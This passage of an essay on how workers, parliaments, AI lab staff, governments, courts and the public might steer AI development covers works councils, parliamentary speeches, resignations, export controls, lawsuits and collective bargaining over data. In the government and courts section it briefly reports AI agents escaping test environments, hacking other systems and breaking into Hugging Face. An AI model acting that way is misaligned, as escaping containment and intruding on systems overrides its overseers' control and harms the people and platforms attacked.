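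Belloc and colleagues also cite contrary results. One study found that German works councils reduced the use of digital technology, except in plants where many people did physically demanding work. Another found that industries bought more robots after strikes, which matches the link between strikes and patents in British textiles. Representatives who meet with managers may affect technology differently from workers who can shut down the plant.

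None of these studies covers generative AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* describes a project on works councils and AI that runs until September 2028, and says the subject is largely unstudied. Robots replace particular manual tasks, whereas AI could do the managerial and specialist jobs that companies would otherwise retrain their staff for. Retraining may therefore protect fewer people this time.

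### What 33 parliaments say about AI and work

Most workers have no union or works council and depend on legislators for any say over AI at work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, September 2026) draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A keyword search found 19,411 that might concern AI or automation. A language model picked out 5,317 that linked AI or automation to work, then recorded whether each speaker saw a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. The model agreed with the main human coder on whether a speech was relevant in 97.8 percent of a test sample.

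In early 2026, still only about 1.7 percent of speeches mentioned AI, and roughly 0.6 percent linked it to work. The speakers' proposals divided as follows.

| Response | Share of all proposals |
|---|---|
| Invest in AI and encourage its use | 55.2% |
| Regulate or restrict it | 21.8% |
| Train workers | 20.6% |
| Compensate workers, for example with income support or shorter hours | 2.3% |

Parties differed mainly over whether AI was a threat. Radical left politicians called it a threat to workers in about nine in ten of the speeches where they took a view, and their parties mostly wanted to regulate it. Greens also tended to see a threat but were evenly split between regulation and investment. Social democrats, the traditional allies of the unions, mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often and on balance preferred to encourage AI. Conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats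 described AI as an opportunity in at least 80 percent of their speeches.

The radical right sided with the conservatives, which is surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation were more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that these parties find it easier to talk about national strength and falling behind other countries than about workplace regulation. In the 1840s British factory workers got the ten-hour day partly because landowners in Parliament had their own quarrel with the manufacturers. In most of these parliaments today, workers have no comparable ally on the right. Trump's support for the dockworkers is an exception, though it concerned one industry.

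Speakers who wanted regulation talked most about copyright and the creative industries, which made up 36 percent of the topic. Algorithmic management and human oversight made up only 13 percent, although they affect many more workers. Perhaps publishers and performers get more attention because they are well organised and have property to defend.

Speeches are an incomplete guide to legislation, because some countries regulate AI without much debate. The data also end before the security incidents and resignations of the summer and autumn. Chueri and Törnberg expect that visible job losses could quickly lead parties, including those on the radical right, to change what they say.

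### What laboratory staff can withhold

A few companies decide which AI systems to build, and they still depend on researchers who are hard to replace. These employees have used that dependence before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google let the contract expire. The victory did not last, because in 2025 Google dropped its published promise not to build AI for weapons.

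In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The company took him back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The episode is good evidence that scarce workers can decide who runs an AI company. In this case they overruled a nonprofit board that had a duty to humanity as a whole and was the only body with the authority to remove the company's management.

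The dissent of autumn 2026 was about safety. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI. He called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio then urged others to resign in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

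In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

No public evidence shows that this pressure stopped either company from training or releasing a model. The companies also had other reasons for caution by then, including lawsuits and government restrictions. A few resignations put little pressure on a company that can hire replacements, and they remove the people most likely to object from the meetings where they could do so. Coxon's resignation seems to have worked mainly by drawing public attention to the risks. A mass walkout like the one OpenAI's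 staff threatened in 2023 would be much harder to ignore, but nobody had organised one over safety by early December.

The staff may not have long to use this power. In November the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI's help with the research. At first this help could give the staff more power, because the company loses more when a researcher leaves if AI tools have multiplied her output. Once AI can do her whole job, losing her costs the company no more than running the AI in her place. Wages in Korinek and Suh's model rise and then collapse for the same reason.

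In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects that AI will probably become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. If that is right, AI lab staff could go from being among the world's most powerful workers to having little leverage within a year or two.

Employees can also pass on what they know, even if their skills are not scarce. A California law in force since January 2026 protects staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Outsiders have few other ways to find out what happens inside a laboratory. METR, for instance, could examine internal data only with Anthropic's agreement, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If AI did most of the research, fewer people could notice a problem, refuse to go along with it or report it.

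### Governments and courts

The US government's action in June 2026 is the clearest case of an outsider changing the release of an AI system. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access only on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A presidential order that month had called for companies to give the government access to top models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

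The government did not need labour to be scarce to do this. But the case is weak evidence that ordinary people can steer AI through the state, because the government had its own security reasons to want control over such models. It has also refused to release information about how the arrangement works, as The Information reported in November, so voters can hardly judge whether officials are using it on their behalf.

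Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research. If they are right, the Commission may have little authority over a model until a company releases it.

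The threat to restrict sales works because AI companies want European customers. Those customers' money comes largely from wages, so this power depends indirectly on the value of their labour. If European incomes fell and AI companies sold mostly to one another, losing the European market would cost them less. The US government, by contrast, can give the leading companies direct orders because they are on its territory.

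American courts may be the next to act. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Four days later California sued OpenAI because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state blames inadequate safeguards.

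California's case looks easier to win because it concerns a specific event and victim, while the nonprofits are asking a judge to halt an entire industry over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. Both cases could take years, and several generations of models might appear before a court rules.

Courts have already changed plans for AI infrastructure. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes a data centre that Google planned at Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile. In February 2024 an environmental court partly annulled its approval, because the assessment had not considered how climate change would affect the local groundwater. Google withdrew the design and announced an air-cooled replacement.

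Ireland's energy regulator used its control of the electricity grid in a similar way. Data centres consumed 22 percent of the country's electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015. New ones must now provide enough generation or storage to match their maximum demand. In parts of west London, by contrast, companies and housebuilders got grid connections in the order they applied, and some housing developers learned they might have to wait until 2037.

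AI companies need land, water and electricity as well as workers. People who live near a proposed data centre can object to it whether or not anyone wants their labour. So far, such objections have affected where and how companies build data centres, but there is little sign that they have changed what companies do inside them. A company can also move to a place where people object less.

### What the public wants

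Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026. In Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if they slowed development.

American policy has followed these views only in part. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centres. This would slow development directly, but Congress has shown little interest. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June lasted less than three weeks.

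This may be partly because people hold these opinions weakly. Pollsters can ask whether AI is moving too fast without mentioning what people would give up by slowing it, and few voters choose a candidate on this issue. The companies also spend heavily on lobbying, as McFerran complains. Chueri and Törnberg think the public in many countries may be more uneasy about AI than parties' positions reflect, although the parties' speeches cannot prove it.

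This gap between opinion and policy opened while most people's work was still in demand, so valuable labour has not been enough to give the public control over AI's development. If people fail to slow AI over the next few years, the value of their labour may be only a small part of the reason.

### Bargaining over data instead of labour

AI companies also need data, which people might be able to withhold even if nobody wanted their work. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate with AI companies over the use of their information. These organisations could ask for payment, reports on how a company uses the data, and limits on what the company builds with it.

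Vincent and colleagues argue that because copying information costs almost nothing, its price in a competitive market falls towards zero, however much it cost to produce. Copyright, secrecy and the difficulty of extracting useful knowledge from a large body of text have kept the price up, but AI removes much of that difficulty. They expect most of the value of information to go to the few companies that can process it on a large scale, leaving other people with little reason to produce more.

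The bargaining model shows why people would have to negotiate together. Suppose an AI company would earn $10 million more from a model trained on the work of 1,000 writers than from one trained without it. Any one writer's work overlaps with the others', so leaving it out would cost the company only $100. If the writers have no other buyer (b = 0) and get half of the surplus (s = 0.5), their incomes are:

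| Situation | The company's loss if they refuse (v) | Each writer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Each writer bargains alone | $100 | $50 |
| All 1,000 bargain together | $10 million | $5,000 |
| They bargain together, but the company can buy substitute data for $1 million | $1 million | $500 |

The last row describes the proposal's main weakness. Substitute data would limit the price of a writer's text, as the power loom limited the weaver's wage. Companies already train models partly on text generated by other models, and on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check. They also have copies of much published work, so a new organisation could withhold only what its members produce from now on. Data bargaining therefore depends on people continuing to produce something that AI cannot produce more cheaply, and labour bargaining depends on nearly the same condition.

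Data that only people can provide, such as what they want, how they feel or what is happening in their town, should keep its value for longer. AI companies learn a great deal of this from their users' conversations. But each user trades this information for a useful service, and a company would notice only if millions of them stopped at once.

Competition law is another obstacle, because independent writers who agree on a common price may be breaking it. British workers had a similar problem under the Combination Acts, though they risked prison. Vincent and colleagues want governments to create clear exemptions. They prefer bargaining to regulation alone because they think AI companies have too much political influence for regulators to manage by themselves, but the exemptions would have to come from the governments those companies influence.

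Authors have won money from an AI company by suing together. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was legal, so the authors' leverage came from the piracy and not from a right to keep their books out of training.

The 2026 Hollywood contracts come closer to bargaining over data, but their terms are narrow. The actors' clause applies when a studio sells an unaffiliated company a licence to train an AI system that the public can buy or use. It doesn't apply if the studio trains its own system. Even when it applies, the union is entitled only to notice and a meeting. Actors and writers are among the best-organised producers of data in the world, so most other people would probably start from a weaker position. For now,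 bargaining over data looks more likely to get some people a payment than to give them a say in what AI companies build.
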